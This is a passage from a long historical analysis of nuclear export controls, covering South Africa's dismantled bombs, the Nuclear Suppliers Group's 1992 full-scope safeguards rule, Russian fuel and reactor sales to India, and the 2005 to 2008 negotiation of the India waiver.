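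F. W. de Klerk became president in September 1989 and soon ordered an end to the weapons programme. The enrichment plant closed in early 1990, and technicians then took the bombs apart. South Africa joined the NPT on 10 July 1991 and signed a full-scope safeguards agreement that September. It first admitted to having had the bombs in March 1993, when de Klerk told parliament.

In that speech de Klerk said that South Africa had built the bombs to deter a Soviet threat in southern Africa, at a time when Cuban troops were in Angola and the country could not count on outside help. A settlement in December 1988 had provided for Cuban withdrawal and Namibian independence, and the Cold War was ending. He said the bombs had become superfluous and were an obstacle to better foreign relations. Some observers suspected that the white government also did not want to leave nuclear weapons to the African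 National Congress. De Klerk had no reason to volunteer this motive, so his silence is only weak evidence against it.

Suppliers' conditions mattered mainly as part of those foreign relations. South Africa was under heavy sanctions because of apartheid, and nuclear trade was a small part of what it stood to regain. It also destroyed its bombs in secret before joining the treaty, which a government trading them for reactor fuel would not have done.

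### Evidence from larger samples

Three cases with so many overlapping causes cannot show how well pressure works in general. *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), by the political scientist Nicholas Miller, uses a much larger sample. It analyses countries around the world from 1950 to 2000, along with a new data set of American non-proliferation sanctions and case studies of South Korea and Taiwan. The sanctions had a poor record of stopping weapons programmes that were already under way. Miller argues that this record is misleading, because the states most vulnerable to sanctions never start a programme and so never appear in it.

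The argument is that once Congress made the threat of sanctions credible in the late 1970s, states that relied heavily on the United States for trade or protection were less likely to seek the bomb. A Brown University profile, *Nicholas Miller*, reports that nearly a dozen states began weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple did so afterwards.

Sanctions are not the only possible explanation for a drop of that size. The NPT gained many members over the same period, and some of the states most interested in the bomb had already tried to get it. Miller's evidence that dependence on the United States goes with restraint is more persuasive than the drop alone, though dependent states may also feel safer under American protection. His measure of dependence also covers trade and security as a whole. A threat to withdraw troops or close a market is far larger than a refusal to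 sell a reactor, so the study provides little evidence of what the Group's conditions achieve by themselves. Its finding on existing programmes does fit India, which had tested before the threat of sanctions became credible.

In a later paper, *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017), Miller found that states with nuclear energy programmes were no more likely than others to seek or acquire nuclear weapons. He argues that this is partly because such programmes attract monitoring and give states more to lose from sanctions. This complicates the case for refusing to sell, because suppliers can threaten to cut off fuel to a buyer that depends on it but have no such leverage over a state that never got a reactor.

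Eliza Gheorghe's *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (2019) argues that when suppliers compete freely, buyers can play them off against one another, and nuclear technology spreads. The great powers try to prevent this, and they are most successful when one of them dominates and least successful when several are intense rivals. Gheorghe's book *Market of Doom* divides the market's history into a competitive period up to 1974, a regulated one from 1975 to 1990, and a tightly controlled one from 1991 to 2014. India and Israel bought early, but by the time Brazil was buying, suppliers were working together.

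This theory explains fairly well why it mattered so much when a state tried to buy nuclear technology. It fits the 1980s less well, since the Group was dormant and Argentina and Brazil could still find other sellers. Early (2020), in *Article Review 136*, describes the theory as an explanation at the level of the international system, which limits how well it can explain what individual states do. In 1991 Argentina, Brazil, India and Pakistan all faced the same tightening market, but only Argentina and Brazil opened their plants to inspection.

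### Why India, Pakistan and Israel did not follow

These states differed most clearly in the dangers they thought they faced. Argentina and Brazil were rivals but not enemies, and had last fought each other in the 1820s. Carasales doubted that their method would work for India and Pakistan or in the Middle East, because two states are unlikely to trust each other on nuclear matters when the rest of their relationship points to conflict. India and Pakistan had fought three wars since 1947. India also had to consider China, which had defeated it in 1962 and which the NPT allowed to keep nuclear weapons, so even a perfect agreement with Pakistan would not have removed India's main argument for the bomb. Israel had fought repeated wars with its neighbours and saw its arsenal as a last resort. De Klerk could tell parliament that the threat had gone, but no leader of India, Pakistan or Israel could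 have said the same in 1991.

The suppliers also had less to offer Israel, India and Pakistan. Israel had no nuclear power stations, so a refusal to sell it fuel had no effect. India had built most of its own programme and had found other fuel for Tarapur. Pakistan had its own enrichment plant.

The United States also did not consistently ask for full inspection. Bell (2023) counts its deals to keep the Israeli, Pakistani and South African arsenals "opaque" among the successes of American policy. Under these deals, the three states would not test or announce their weapons. Washington wanted Pakistan's help against Soviet forces in Afghanistan through most of the 1980s, and it kept sending Pakistan aid until 1990. The United States had the strictest export law, but it was willing to accept much less from Israel and Pakistan than that law demanded.

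Argentina joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 1994, South Africa in 1995 and Brazil in 1996. Brazil had not yet joined the NPT, but the Group admitted it because of its full-scope safeguards and its commitments under the Treaty of Tlatelolco.

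## The 1992 rule and Russia's sales to India under its exceptions

On 3 April 1992, at a meeting in Warsaw, the suppliers made full-scope safeguards a common condition of sale. Argentina, Brazil and South Africa had already signed full-scope agreements, so the rule mainly blocked sales to India, Pakistan and Israel. Russia, a member of the Group, badly wanted to keep India as a customer.

### Why the suppliers could agree

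Stewart gives the discovery of Iraq's secret weapons programme as the main reason the Group met again, in The Hague in March 1991. But the full-scope rule would not have blocked any sale to Iraq, which was an NPT party and already had full-scope safeguards. Iraq had bought dual-use goods that were not on the trigger list and used them to make things that were. The members responded directly to that with a control list of some 65 dual-use items, which they adopted in Warsaw along with the full-scope rule. In its press statement, the Nuclear Suppliers Group (1992) presented the dual-use list as its main achievement and the full-scope rule as "a further major outcome". The discovery probably helped the full-scope rule indirectly, by getting the suppliers to meet again and making stricter controls easier to defend.

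The change in France's position mattered more directly. By March 1991 France was telling other governments that it could accept the full-scope condition and was reconsidering its refusal to join the NPT. After Iraq, it wanted to launch non-proliferation and disarmament initiatives, especially for the Middle East, and it would have had little credibility on disarmament while outside the treaty. De Gaulle's policy of staying out also made less sense once the Cold War was over.

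France decided to join the NPT in 1991 but did not accede until 3 August 1992, four months after the Warsaw meeting, so the Group adopted the rule while one of its main exporters was still formally outside the treaty. This was possible because the rule depends on what the buyer has agreed with the IAEA, not on the seller's treaty status. Stewart writes that French membership made the rule straightforward, since the suppliers could then adopt it without affecting trade among themselves. Because France had not yet acceded, its decision to join must have been enough.

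Most members had also adopted some version of the condition on their own. The United States, Canada, Australia and Germany had done so by 1990, and *Page 4 from FCO 177-96* (2023), a summary of a British government file, adds Britain, France, Belgium and Switzerland. President Boris Yeltsin wrote the condition into Russian law in Decree 312 on 27 March 1992, a week before the Warsaw decision, according to *Reforming Nuclear Export Controls* (Anthony, Ahlström and Fedchenko, 2007), a study for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI. A government that had already given up these sales lost little by agreeing to a common rule and gained some protection against being undercut. British officials noted after the meeting that the national conditions had varied and that governments had applied them unevenly. They thought the common public commitment was perhaps the most important result.

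### What the members agreed in Warsaw

The policy has four clauses, set out in the IAEA's *Statement on Full-Scope Safeguards* (1992). Under the first, members should sell trigger-list items to a non-nuclear-weapon state only if it has a full-scope safeguards agreement in force, covering all nuclear material "in its current and future peaceful nuclear activities". A buyer therefore cannot qualify with an unratified agreement or one that covers only its existing plants. The clause also covers technology, which the NPT's export article omits. The press statement described the rule as applying to "significant, new" exports, but the clause sets no threshold of significance.

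The second clause, the safety exception, allows a member to sell to a state without full-scope safeguards in "exceptional cases", when the transfer is "deemed essential for the safe operation of existing facilities" and those facilities are under safeguards. The clause does not specify who decides what is essential, and in practice the seller's government does, though it should inform the other members and, "if appropriate", consult them.

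The third clause exempts "existing agreements and contracts", although the members stressed the importance of bringing all supplies into line with the rule. British officials took this to mean that sellers would bring old contracts into line as soon as possible. The clause sets no deadline, and it is wider than it may look because an agreement between two governments can promise cooperation for decades before anybody orders a reactor.

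The fourth clause allows members to add their own conditions, so the rule is a minimum. Canada, for instance, requires control over the reprocessing of its fuel and the right to conduct its own inspections if the IAEA cannot. The statement ends with an appeal to all other exporters to adopt the same policy.

The rule entered the Guidelines in the second revision of Part 1, which the IAEA published in 1995. Paragraph 4(a) contains the condition, 4(b) the safety exception and 4(c) the existing-contracts exception. *Stronger International Safeguards as a Condition of Supply to Nuclear Energy Programs* (Bowen, 2021) quotes the later wording of 4(c), which is more exact than the Warsaw text. It exempts agreements and contracts drawn up on or before 3 April 1992. For a country that adheres to the Guidelines later, the rule applies only to agreements drawn up after that country adheres. An exporter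 that joins late can therefore complete deals that the rule would have barred an earlier member from making. China, which joined in 2004, later relied on this provision for reactors in Pakistan.

The condition also gained support from outside the Group in 1995, when the NPT's members met in New York in April and May and decided to extend the treaty. The NPT Conference's *Principles and Objectives for Nuclear Non-Proliferation and Disarmament* (1995), adopted alongside the extension, states that new supply arrangements with non-nuclear-weapon states should require full-scope safeguards as a "necessary precondition". It also calls for a legally binding commitment by the buyer never to acquire nuclear weapons, which the Group's rule does not require. Like the Group, the conference limited the condition to new arrangements, but its paragraph on supply has no safety exception. The endorsement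 created no new means of enforcement, but it made the condition harder to dismiss as the sellers' private policy, because many of the governments that endorsed it were buyers.

### Two reactors at Kudankulam

Russia used the existing-contracts exception for a power station at Kudankulam, in the southern Indian state of Tamil Nadu. Negotiations had begun in 1979, and Mikhail Gorbachev and Rajiv Gandhi signed an agreement for two reactors in New Delhi on 20 November 1988. Because the agreement came before the 1992 rule, Russia's claim that the rule did not apply was sound on the dates alone.

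However, some of the terms were newer than the agreement. The 1988 plan was to return the spent fuel to the Soviet Union for reprocessing, but under the later arrangement India keeps it under IAEA safeguards. A Russian company signed a $400 million contract in February 2003 to supply fuel until 2010, and Russia is to keep supplying fuel for as long as the station runs. The exception therefore allows new exports for decades, whereas British officials in 1992 had expected quick alignment.

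Russia had good commercial reasons to keep the project. Domestic demand for new nuclear power equipment had almost disappeared in the 1990s, and exports to India helped the industry survive. Moscow also agreed to finance 85 per cent of the construction cost with long-term loans.

Both governments wanted more reactors at Kudankulam, which has room for eight, but Russia accepted that the 1988 agreement covered only two. Alexander Rumyantsev, who became Russia's atomic energy minister in March 2001, acknowledged that the Guidelines restricted new sales and hoped for "some sort of memorandum" that would give India a special status. Russia had reportedly just proposed making India an associate member of the Group and received a very negative response. Rumyantsev's ministry argued that India already had its own weapons technology, had never passed it on, and had no alternative to nuclear power.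 In November 2003, Russia offered to moor floating nuclear power stations off the Indian coast. Russian crews would run them and India would buy only the electricity, so Russia would technically not be transferring any reactors. Rumyantsev's successor, Sergei Kirienko, said in April 2006 that Russian investment would still have to wait until the Group lifted its restrictions.

A government that thought the rule had no force would hardly have gone to this trouble. The rule probably delayed at least four more reactors, the number Kirienko discussed with Indian officials. That delay is better evidence of the rule's force than the dispute over Kudankulam, because the members had agreed in advance to exempt older agreements.

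### Fuel for Tarapur from China and Russia

When France began to require full-scope safeguards, it stopped supplying fuel to the American-built station at Tarapur. Anthony and colleagues date the last French deliveries to 1991, two years earlier than some other accounts. India then turned to China and reached an agreement in 1995. China was not yet in the Group, so the Warsaw rule did not bind it, and it had evidently not taken up the appeal to other exporters. China stopped supplying India after the Indian nuclear tests of 1998. India had kept plants closed to inspectors throughout the years of Chinese supply, so the tests were the reason China stopped.

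The next supplier, Russia, was a member of the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Decree 312 had copied the Guidelines' full-scope condition but not the exceptions, so Russian law was at first stricter. In May 2000, just after Vladimir Putin's inauguration, Russia amended the decree to add the safety exception. That August a Russian plant agreed to supply Tarapur with about 58 tonnes of low-enriched uranium pellets, and Moscow justified the sale on safety grounds.

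The justification was weak. Tarapur was an existing facility under safeguards, so it met those two tests, but it is hard to see how fresh fuel was essential for its safe operation. A reactor without fuel shuts down and stops producing electricity. The operator still has to look after the spent fuel, but new fuel does not help with that. Russia could argue that an operator short of fuel may be tempted to run old fuel for too long. But every reactor needs fuel, so accepting that argument would extend the exception to fuel for any safeguarded reactor and leave little of the rule's restriction on fuel. A replacement valve or a repair to a cooling system would have been a much more natural use of the clause.

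Nearly all the other members of the Group, which then had 39, seem to have objected. The Arms Control Association's *Russia Ships Nuclear Fuel to India* quotes the US State Department's account of a December 2000 meeting where the "overwhelming majority" expressed "strong concerns" and regarded the sale as inconsistent with Russia's commitments. The State Department gave no number. Anthony and colleagues name Belarus as the only other member that did not criticize the sale.

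The objectors could do very little through the Group. Russia had to inform them and perhaps consult them, and the matter had come up at the December meeting before any fuel left Russia. The Guidelines provide for consultations when a supplier believes that someone has broken an understanding, for example if a buyer tests a nuclear device or violates safeguards. According to the Congressional Research Service, members can then agree to cut off supplies, but only by consensus, so Russia could have blocked a cutoff. The procedure also mainly concerns misconduct by buyers, and the Group has no procedure for expelling a member.

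Deliveries began in mid-February 2001. The United States called the shipment a violation, asked Russia to cancel the arrangement, and said that Russian transfers of sensitive technology would be an important item on the new Bush administration's agenda. Evgeny Adamov, the Russian atomic energy minister before Rumyantsev, had already hinted publicly that Russia might leave the Group if the Group kept causing trouble for Russian nuclear trade. The other suppliers probably took that threat seriously, because Russia was holding back on reactor sales to India as a member and could have sold as many as it liked after leaving without breaking any promise to them.

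The criticism may have had some effect later. Anthony and colleagues cite a December 2004 report in The Hindu, an Indian newspaper, headlined "Russian fuel for Tarapur ruled out". But in March 2006 Russia agreed to supply Tarapur again, and again invoked the safety exception. Rediff's *Russian fuel for Tarapur within NSG guidelines* (2006) quotes Indian sources saying the station urgently needed the fuel to avoid shutting down, which again sounds more like an argument about electricity than about safety. The United States expressed reservations, though by then it was asking the Group to exempt India from the full-scope condition.

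### Why the condition has not become stricter

In 1997 the IAEA's board responded to Iraq's hidden programme by approving the Additional Protocol, which a state adds to its existing safeguards agreement. Under the protocol, the state reports much more about its nuclear activities and gives inspectors wider access, so that they can check whether it has declared everything. The suppliers' obvious next step was to require the protocol as well.

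At their annual meeting in 2000, the Group's members encouraged states to conclude an Additional Protocol with the IAEA. President George W. Bush proposed making it a condition of supply in February 2004, and the G8 group of industrialised states endorsed the idea. Anthony and colleagues wrote in 2007 that adoption of this condition seemed inevitable. Yet the Group's description of itself, which the IAEA circulated in May 2026, lists the changes to its rules up to 2025 and does not include such a general condition among them.

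The main obstacle to requiring an Additional Protocol was that it would have restricted members' imports. The 1992 full-scope rule had affected only sales to a few states outside the Group. Argentina and Brazil, which had since joined, both had power reactors, and neither had signed an Additional Protocol. Bowen points out that an immediate requirement would have stopped them, and Belarus, from importing fuel and equipment for their reactors until they brought a protocol into force, which has taken some countries years. Because they were members, the states that would have lost most could veto the change.

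Others opposed the condition for different reasons. Arms Control Today's *Nuclear Suppliers Still Split on U.S.-Indian Deal*, a report on the Group's 2006 meeting, lists South Africa, France and Russia among the opponents. South Africa observed that Russia and the United States, among others, had not yet brought their own protocols into force. The article gives commercial interest as the presumed reason for France's and Russia's objections. This is plausible because both were major exporters, but the article offers no direct evidence. By 2021 China was also supplying reactors to Pakistan, which had no protocol. The Non-Aligned Movement, a group of about 120 mostly developing countries, argues that the condition would violate the NPT's promise of the fullest possible nuclear exchange. Some of its members, such as South Africa, also belong to the Group.

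There are also more respectable arguments against the condition. Anthony and colleagues warn of substitution and cite the example of North Korea. Strict criteria would have excluded North Korea from all nuclear trade after 1993, but in 1994 the United States offered it two power reactors as part of a deal to restrain its weapons programme. That deal eventually collapsed, so it is mixed evidence for flexibility. The substitution argument is stronger, although it counts equally against the 1992 rule, which the members adopted anyway.

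The Group has tightened other rules. Since 1994 members are supposed to refuse any sale that they think would contribute to proliferation, even if the buyer meets every formal condition. In 2004 they agreed to control unlisted goods intended for a weapons programme, and in 2005 they asked sellers to arrange substitute inspections in case the IAEA can no longer do its work in the buyer's country. These changes probably passed because they mostly left each government to judge its own cases and none automatically cut off an existing customer.

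The members did accept the Additional Protocol as a condition, but only for enrichment and reprocessing exports. Horner reports in *NSG Revises Rules on Sensitive Exports* that this took them seven years. The rule they adopted in June 2011 requires the buyer to have an Additional Protocol or, until it has one, a regional inspection arrangement approved by the IAEA's board. Argentina and Brazil already had such an arrangement in ABACC, so they could agree to the rule without signing a protocol.

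Bowen suggests adopting a general condition in a similar way, by giving states several years to comply or by exempting existing contracts. The exemption would let China keep supplying Pakistan and might remove China's reason to object. But as Bowen acknowledges, the members would first have to agree on which contracts counted as existing, and the exemption could later be misused.

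## How the India waiver was negotiated, 2005 to 2008

Russia had tried and failed to get India special status in the Group. In July 2005 the United States began seeking the same status for India, although four years earlier it had called Russia's supply of fuel for Tarapur a violation. President George W. Bush and the Indian prime minister, Manmohan Singh, announced the outline of a deal in Washington on 18 July.

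In the *Joint Statement by President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh* (2005), Bush promised to ask Congress to change American law and to work with other governments to "adjust international regimes" so that India could buy nuclear goods. In return, India promised to separate its civilian plants from its military ones, open the civilian ones to the IAEA and accept an Additional Protocol for them. It also promised to continue its moratorium on nuclear tests, keep enrichment and reprocessing technology from states that lacked it, and follow the Group's export rules. India did not promise to join the NPT, limit its arsenal or stop making material for bombs.

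### What each government wanted

American officials mainly wanted a strategic partner. In April 2006 Condoleezza Rice, the Secretary of State, told the Senate that India could be "a pillar of stability in a rapidly changing Asia" and that nuclear restrictions were an obstacle to closer relations. Rice (2006), in *The U.S.-India Civilian Nuclear Cooperation Agreement*, also listed cleaner energy, less Indian reliance on Iran and thousands of American jobs as benefits, but she put the partnership first.

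Rice did not describe the deal as a way to balance China, but Ashton Carter, then a Harvard professor and later US defence secretary, did. In *Assessing the India Deal*, Carter (2006) told the same committee that the United States should above all expect India to be a possible counterweight to China, and that neither government would want to say so in public. He thought Washington had made nuclear concessions to gain benefits elsewhere. He also hoped for Indian help in a crisis in Pakistan and against Iran's nuclear programme. India had already voted with the United States against Iran twice at the IAEA, in September 2005 and February 2006.

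India's uranium mines were not keeping up with its reactors, and the 1992 rule prevented the country from importing more. Four days before the Washington meeting, Dawn's *Manmohan in quest of nuclear fuel* (2005) reported that India's energy and security officials were pressing Singh to win access to foreign fuel and at least six foreign reactors. India also wanted recognition as a nuclear power, which Ashton Carter called a thirty-year quest.

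Other suppliers wanted to sell to India. By late 2007 France had agreed with India on six reactors and Russia on four more, according to *NSG Waiver for India* (Srivastava, 2008). Britain also supported the deal, so the United States did not need to persuade its main competitors in the reactor market. The opposition came mostly from smaller countries with little to sell.

### Four approvals, each waiting for another

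Congress passed the Hyde Act in December 2006. The act let the president exempt an agreement with India from the full-scope condition that Congress had imposed in 1978. Before he could do so, according to the Congressional Research Service (2008), the two governments had to finish a bilateral agreement, the IAEA's board had to approve a safeguards agreement for India, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group had to agree to an exception by consensus. Congress would then vote again. The act also required American trade to stop if India tested a nuclear device, unless the president intervened.

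The bilateral agreement, known as the "123 agreement" after a section of the US Atomic Energy Act, was ready in July 2007. Either government could end it, and the United States could then ask for the return of what it had supplied. Washington could therefore still threaten to cut off supply if India tested a nuclear weapon, but the agreement did not bind any other supplier.

The next step, a safeguards agreement with the IAEA, nearly brought down the Indian government. Negotiators finished a draft in March 2008, but the Communist parties that kept Singh's coalition in power opposed closer ties with the United States and objected to completing the agreement. The main opposition party, the Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), said the deal would cripple India's weapons programme. Singh sent the draft to the IAEA anyway and had to face a confidence vote on 22 July. He won by 275 to 256, amid allegations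 of bribery, after six members were released from jail to vote. The Arms Control Association's *U.S.-Indian Nuclear Deal Reaches NSG Brink* describes the vote as a referendum on the nuclear deal as well as on Singh.

The IAEA board approved the safeguards agreement by consensus on 1 August. Pakistan had complained that the board did not know which plants the agreement would cover. India had circulated a list by then, but India was not expected to bring the agreement into force until it had a satisfactory decision from the Group and contracts for fuel. India thus avoided opening more plants to inspection before it knew what it would get in return.

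By then Congress expected to sit only from 8 to 26 September before the November elections, and Bush would leave office in January. The Hyde Act also required the bilateral agreement to remain before Congress for thirty days of continuous session. A member of the Group might therefore have been able to stop the deal by delaying it a few weeks rather than rejecting it.

### What the first draft left out

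The United States had shown the Group a draft exemption in March 2006. *Comparison of the NSG drafts and what is it for India* (2008), an Indian blog post, reprints it alongside the version Washington submitted on 6 August 2008. Under the 2006 text, a member could sell to India if satisfied that India "continues to fully meet" its commitments. The 2008 text only welcomed those commitments before allowing the trade. It also referred to India's "participation" in decisions on changes to the Guidelines, although India was not a member. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Proposal for India-Specific Exemption from Nuclear Suppliers Group Guidelines* (2008) attributes the weaker text to Indian demands.

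The Group met on 21 and 22 August, and members offered more than fifty amendments. Austria, Ireland, New Zealand, Norway, Switzerland and the Netherlands led the critics. The Irish government had already told the Oireachtas, Ireland's parliament, in 2006 that the deal raised "fundamental concerns" because India was outside the NPT. Canada and Japan also reportedly supported some changes.

A confidential cable, US Embassy Wellington's *New Zealand has Conditions for Us-India Deal* (2008), gives the most exact account of one critic's demands. The day before the meeting, Phil Goff, New Zealand's disarmament minister, gave the American ambassador five conditions. Goff wanted every member to stop nuclear trade with India if it conducted a nuclear test, as American law already required of the United States. He also wanted an Additional Protocol as a condition of supply, limits on enrichment and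 reprocessing transfers, a review perhaps every two years, and the return of fuel and equipment to all suppliers if India ended inspections on its own.

The United States circulated a revised draft on 31 August. *India, U.S. agree on amended NSG draft waiver* (Varadarajan, 2008) had already reported 24 hours of talks with India over the wording. *Revised U.S. Proposal for India-Specific Exemption from Nuclear Suppliers Group Is Inadequate* (Kimball, 2008) lists only two changes and calls both cosmetic. Daryl Kimball ran the Arms Control Association and campaigned against the deal, but the texts support his assessment.

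| Condition the critics sought | US draft of 6 August | Revised draft of 31 August |
|---|---|---|
| An end to trade if India tests | A welcome for India's moratorium, with no penalty for a test | A right for any member to call a meeting if "circumstances" require it |
| A bar on enrichment and reprocessing sales to India | Only the Guidelines' general call for restraint | No real change |
| Periodic review of India's conduct | Consultation "through regular channels" | A duty to tell other members about cooperation with India |
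| An Additional Protocol before any sale | A welcome for India's promise to sign one | No real change |

The critics wanted the Group to adopt a rule that the United States had already adopted for itself, which was to stop nuclear sales to India if it conducted a test. Howard Berman, who chaired the House foreign affairs committee, wanted the same rule. In a letter to Rice on 5 August, he warned that an exemption without conditions would put American companies at a severe disadvantage, because they would have to stop selling after a test while others could continue. Goff made a similar point to the ambassador, saying that France and Russia might put commercial interests first.

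The Bush administration resisted the condition because India would not accept it. Pranab Mukherjee, India's foreign minister, said in August that India could not accept "prescriptive conditionalities". According to the parliamentary record, he told members that India had a sovereign right to test nuclear weapons and would use it if the national interest required. Singh had just survived a vote in which the BJP accused him of giving that right away, and an explicit ban on testing would have proved the accusation correct.

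The administration answered that each supplier could still decide to stop selling. That is true, but India could then turn to another seller, as it had done at Tarapur. On 2 September Berman released written answers in which the administration had told Congress that its fuel promises were not meant to protect India from the consequences of a nuclear test. Singh's opponents said he had told them the opposite.

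### Three days in Vienna

The Group met again on 4 September. Its official account, *NSG Public Statement* (2008), records little more than that members exchanged views and reached consensus. Most of what is known about the talks comes from officials who spoke to reporters, usually anonymously.

Kimball had written on 3 September that a decision that week was highly unlikely. But by the end of the first day, only seven countries were still holding out, according to Srivastava. On the second day, India gave them assurances they could cite. In *Statement by External Affairs Minister of India Shri Pranab Mukherjee* (Mukherjee, 2008), India said it remained committed to its "voluntary, unilateral moratorium" on nuclear testing, would not be a source of enrichment or reprocessing technology for others, and was working with the IAEA on an Additional Protocol. It also repeated its policy of not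 using nuclear weapons first.

Almost all of this was already in the 2005 joint statement. Even so, a European diplomat told Varadarajan (2008, *NSG waiver enables member states to provide India full civil nuclear cooperation*) that the new statement was the turning point. Critics wanted the exemption to depend on India's promises, but India refused to make its statement part of the decision. The compromise described the promises as the basis for the exemption but did not say that trade would end if India broke them. Governments that needed to show a concession at home could cite this wording, and India could say that it had accepted no new obligation.

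The debate over enrichment and reprocessing technology took a similar course. Some members wanted an explicit ban on selling it to India, and others resisted. Argentina and Brazil, which wanted their own fuel industries, objected even to language that treated limits on these technologies as a non-proliferation measure. The members who wanted a ban settled for assurances from other members that nobody currently intended to sell India the technology. They also expected the Group to soon adopt a general rule excluding buyers outside the NPT. Arms Control Association's *NSG, Congress Approve Nuclear Trade with India* reports that this expectation helped the United States talk them out of a ban.

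The group of six broke up that night. The Netherlands and Norway dropped their objections once the text mentioned Mukherjee's statement, and Switzerland followed by about one in the morning. When the meeting adjourned, Austria, Ireland, New Zealand, Japan and China had still not agreed.

The pressure on Ireland is the best documented. On 5 September, Bush and the British prime minister, Gordon Brown, called the Irish prime minister, Brian Cowen. Cowen also received a letter that day from President Nicolas Sarkozy of France, who noted that 25 of the 27 EU members supported the exemption. An Irish source told Fitzgerald, for *Ireland's 'David' succumbs to nuclear 'Goliaths'*, that Bush's call was friendly and contained no threats. Austrian diplomats told the Irish that three objectors were too few. "Ireland never considered going it alone," the source said. Irish officials were also thinking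 about future Indian investment.

Other accounts describe pressure during the talks. A European diplomat told Varadarajan that several governments had been "leaned on at the highest levels". The Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF) quotes an account of "nasty threats" and intimidation but does not say who made them. John Rood, the chief American negotiator, told the Senate that the United States had made no side deals. These statements could all be true, because a small country can understand without an explicit threat that the United States, Britain, France and India all want it to give way.

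Describing the method to Varadarajan, an Indian official said the objectors were a problem as long as they stayed together, but "none of them wanted to be the last man standing". Each had a veto, but using it alone would have meant taking all the blame from the United States and from India, a large future market. In this account New Zealand gave way last, though Srivastava says it agreed earlier. Goff said afterwards, in Scoop's *Nuclear Suppliers Group approves Indian exemption* (2008), that India's statement had met New Zealand's concerns "to a significant degree".

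The Group adopted the exemption shortly before noon on 6 September. New Zealand said it expected the exemption to become void if India conducted a nuclear test, and Japan and Ireland made similar statements. In a statement published by its embassy in Washington, India called the result a "clean waiver".

### What China was doing

China's aims were less clear than those of the six. For *China ‘overestimated’ the strength of India’s critics at NSG*, Varadarajan (2008) interviewed diplomats from several delegations within days of the meeting and got conflicting answers. The diplomats did agree that Chinese delegates quietly supported the six, proposed many small amendments on the Friday, and suggested wording that might have let other states, meaning Pakistan, seek a similar exemption. Nearly everyone rejected that idea, including the six. Late that evening the Chinese asked for an adjournment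 to get instructions from Beijing, and two senior delegates left the room.

One diplomat from the six thought China had hoped that delay would make India walk away and that the six would be blamed. A European diplomat thought the Chinese were mainly angry that Washington had not consulted them. The call for an adjournment fits the first explanation a little better, because it was already morning in Beijing when the meeting broke up and officials there could have replied. But China did not block the decision, and it told India that it agreed before the Group reached consensus.

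India's national security adviser, M. K. Narayanan, said China had broken assurances given by its president and prime minister. China's foreign minister, Yang Jiechi, replied that China had been constructive (Rediff, *We did nothing to block waiver at NSG*, 2008). China's chief delegate gave a better indication of what it wanted next when he said, according to Dawn, that he hoped the Group would "equally address the aspirations of all parties". Indian reporters took this as a reference to Pakistan.

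### Congress votes again

Bush sent the bilateral agreement to Congress on 10 September, and Congress waived the thirty-day waiting period. The House, which had voted in 1980 to block fuel for Tarapur, approved nuclear trade with India by 298 to 117 on 27 September. The Senate approved it by 86 to 13 on 1 October. Berman had agreed to a quick vote after Rice promised that the United States would give its "highest priority" to a Group ban on enrichment and reprocessing sales to states outside the NPT.

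Senators Byron Dorgan and Jeff Bingaman proposed an amendment to end nuclear trade if India conducted a nuclear test. The bill's managers said that existing law made it unnecessary, and the Senate voted it down. France had signed its own nuclear agreement with India the day before the vote, so Berman's worry that foreign companies would get a head start was reasonable.

### Was India coming in, or getting paid for staying out?

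Supporters argued that the existing policy had failed. Rice told the Senate that decades of restrictions had had "no effect" on India's development of nuclear weapons, and Srivastava added that asking India to join the NPT was futile. Supporters thought it better to have inspectors in most of India's reactors than to insist on all of them and get only a few. Mohamed ElBaradei, the IAEA's director general, agreed, and his support mattered to the Irish government.

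Ashton Carter wanted Congress to approve the deal but thought India had given little. The administration praised India's record on nuclear exports and also presented better Indian export controls as a gain from the deal. Carter pointed out that a Security Council resolution already required such controls, so India had "sold the same horse a second time". The deal did increase inspections, but India chose which reactors to open and kept the ones it wanted for weapons closed to inspectors, so the suppliers gained less than the number of inspected plants suggests.

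Opponents also argued, in a critique published by the Carnegie Endowment (2006), a Washington research institute, that imported fuel would free India's scarce uranium for weapons. This was the substitution argument behind the 1992 rule. Rice replied that nothing foreign suppliers provided would add to India's military stockpile. That did not address the argument, because the critics had not claimed that India would put foreign uranium into bombs. A better reply would have been that India did not want a much larger arsenal, so extra uranium would make little difference. Carter came close when he noted that India said it wanted only a "minimum deterrent".

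The argument about fairness was harder to answer. Goff told the American ambassador that countries which had given up nuclear programmes to join the NPT would see a double standard. Carter expected little effect on North Korea or Iran, which had stronger reasons for their programmes. He worried more that states considering a bomb in the future might conclude that they would be forgiven if they waited long enough. He also worried that loyal suppliers might start deciding for themselves where the rules applied.

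Supporters replied that India had not passed its weapons technology to others, unlike Pakistan, where the scientist A. Q. Khan had run a smuggling network. They also argued that few states would want to go through thirty years of exclusion from nuclear trade, as India had. I find this second reply fairly persuasive about small states, which could not count on becoming as useful to Washington as India had. It does much less to reassure suppliers, because it includes no rule for deciding when a state has been excluded for long enough.

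WILPF argued that the exemption was also illegal. It cited the NPT's ban on helping non-nuclear-weapon states get nuclear weapons, the 1995 decision endorsing full-scope safeguards, and a Security Council resolution passed after the 1998 tests. The exemption conflicted most plainly with the 1995 decision, since nearly all the Group's members had helped make it. Whether fuel for an inspected reactor counts as help with weapons is more debatable and depends on the same substitution argument.

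### What they predicted

Both sides made testable forecasts. Rice told the Senate that the deal might create 3,000 to 5,000 direct American jobs and 10,000 to 15,000 indirect ones. India's foreign secretary wrote in September 2008 that India intended to buy American reactors with at least 10,000 megawatts of capacity, on acceptable commercial terms. Carter, however, predicted that nuclear power's share of India's electricity, then about 3 per cent, would stay in single digits even with American help.

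*Statement of John C. Rood* (2008) said that the share of India's nuclear power capacity under safeguards would rise from 19 per cent to 65 per cent by 2014, and perhaps later to 80 per cent. Srivastava expected about 90 per cent of all Indian facilities to come under safeguards over time, assuming that India would build every future power reactor as a civilian one.

Rice predicted that the deal would not cause an arms race in South Asia. Kimball (2008), in *Text, Analysis, and Response to NSG "Statement on Civil Nuclear Cooperation"*, predicted that India would reserve its own uranium for bombs and that Pakistan would respond in kind. Both arsenals were already growing, so a better test of Kimball's prediction than further growth was whether India used imported fuel in its civilian reactors and produced more plutonium in the others. The Stimson Center argued that a guaranteed fuel supply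 would make a new Indian test more likely. Kimball thought that most suppliers would stop trading if India did test, whatever the text required.

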